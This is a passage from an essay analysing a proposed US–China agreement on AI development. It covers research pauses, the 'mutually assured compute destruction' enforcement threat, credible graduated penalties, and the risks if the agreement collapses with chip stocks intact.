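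Still, an agreement could settle some things in advance without a deciding vote, most importantly whether disputed research must stop while the countries argue about it. If it must stop, China has to persuade the Americans to let it resume, and will probably have to offer something in return. If it may continue, the Americans have to persuade China to stop it, while the Chinese company gets closer to a product. The countries could agree to stop the research for 90 days while a joint panel reports, and require a further decision to extend the ban. A country could abuse this by objecting to everything its rival did, so they might also limit each side to a few objections a year.

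Under MIRI's agreement, the cautious default would be permanent, since either country could veto an exception. Plan A aims to let useful research continue, which makes the choice harder.

### The threat behind the deal

If talks fail, each government can cripple the other's AI industry. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes one version, in which the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it could presumably stop sending the messages or attack the data centres. The United States would have the same power over China's chips.

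The threat is supposed to make breaking the agreement pointless, because a government that broke it would lose the chips it needed to race. But the critic of the AI Futures Project thinks the nuclear comparison is misleading. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it, but a dangerous training run may be visible only to experts who disagree about what it means. A government would therefore have to worry that its rival might miss a real violation, or think it had seen one when there was none.

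The American government would also have to worry about blackmail. Businesses in the scenario rely on AI for nearly everything, so the power to switch off the chips could provide leverage in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's did, Chinese leaders might even come out ahead by destroying both countries' chips. Chinese leaders might also hesitate to put their economy at the mercy of an erratic American president. Each country's leader would accept a definite new danger in exchange for protection against a more speculative one.

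A smaller penalty would be more believable, because nobody would expect China to wreck the world economy over an American company's unapproved weekend experiment. China might credibly switch off 2% of American chips for a month, and the agreement could specify which violations justified that. Such penalties could still escalate if the United States retaliated, but the two governments would have several chances to stop.

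### What if it collapsed?

A reader of the scenario asked what would happen to the American lead. While the agreement lasted, China would catch up to the permitted level, and nobody could pull ahead again because all research would be public. If the agreement then failed, dozens of laboratories around the world might build superintelligence, instead of the one company that might have built it before.

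It could be very dangerous for rival teams to know they are equally capable. In the Armstrong model, two completely hostile teams that know this take no precautions, because any precaution would let the other win the race.

One author denied that Plan A would use up the lead, arguing that by 2040 both governments would be confident that nobody had a covert project. That addresses secret cheating during the agreement, but the reader was asking about laboratories that had obeyed the rules. For those, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* aims to let other companies and countries catch up, because if one company has a commanding lead, its owners or its government may be able to dominate everyone else. A level start is better if you fear a single winner more than a reckless race. Years of safety research before the agreement collapsed would also help, since everyone could use the published results.

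The stock of chips makes a collapse of the agreement worse. Forethought argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. If extinction were already 99% likely, a much faster race could hardly raise the risk. If it were only 10% likely, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, a collapse that released a huge stock of chips could raise the risk greatly.

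Suppose, using invented numbers, that an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without an agreement, 5% under one that holds, and 40% if it collapses with the chips intact. For the optimist, the agreement makes the world safer only if the chance of such a collapse is below about 14%. A pessimist might put the same risks at 80%, 15% and 90%, and would favour the agreement unless the chance of collapse was above about 87%. The two could therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they held the same views on Chinese and American politics.

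Destroying the chips is the proposed remedy for this as well. If the agreement failed and each side disabled the other's data centres, neither would have much left to race with. This is more plausible than a promise to disarm, because neither government would have to give up its own chips voluntarily. But any chips that inspectors had never found would survive, and whoever had hidden the most would start the next race ahead.
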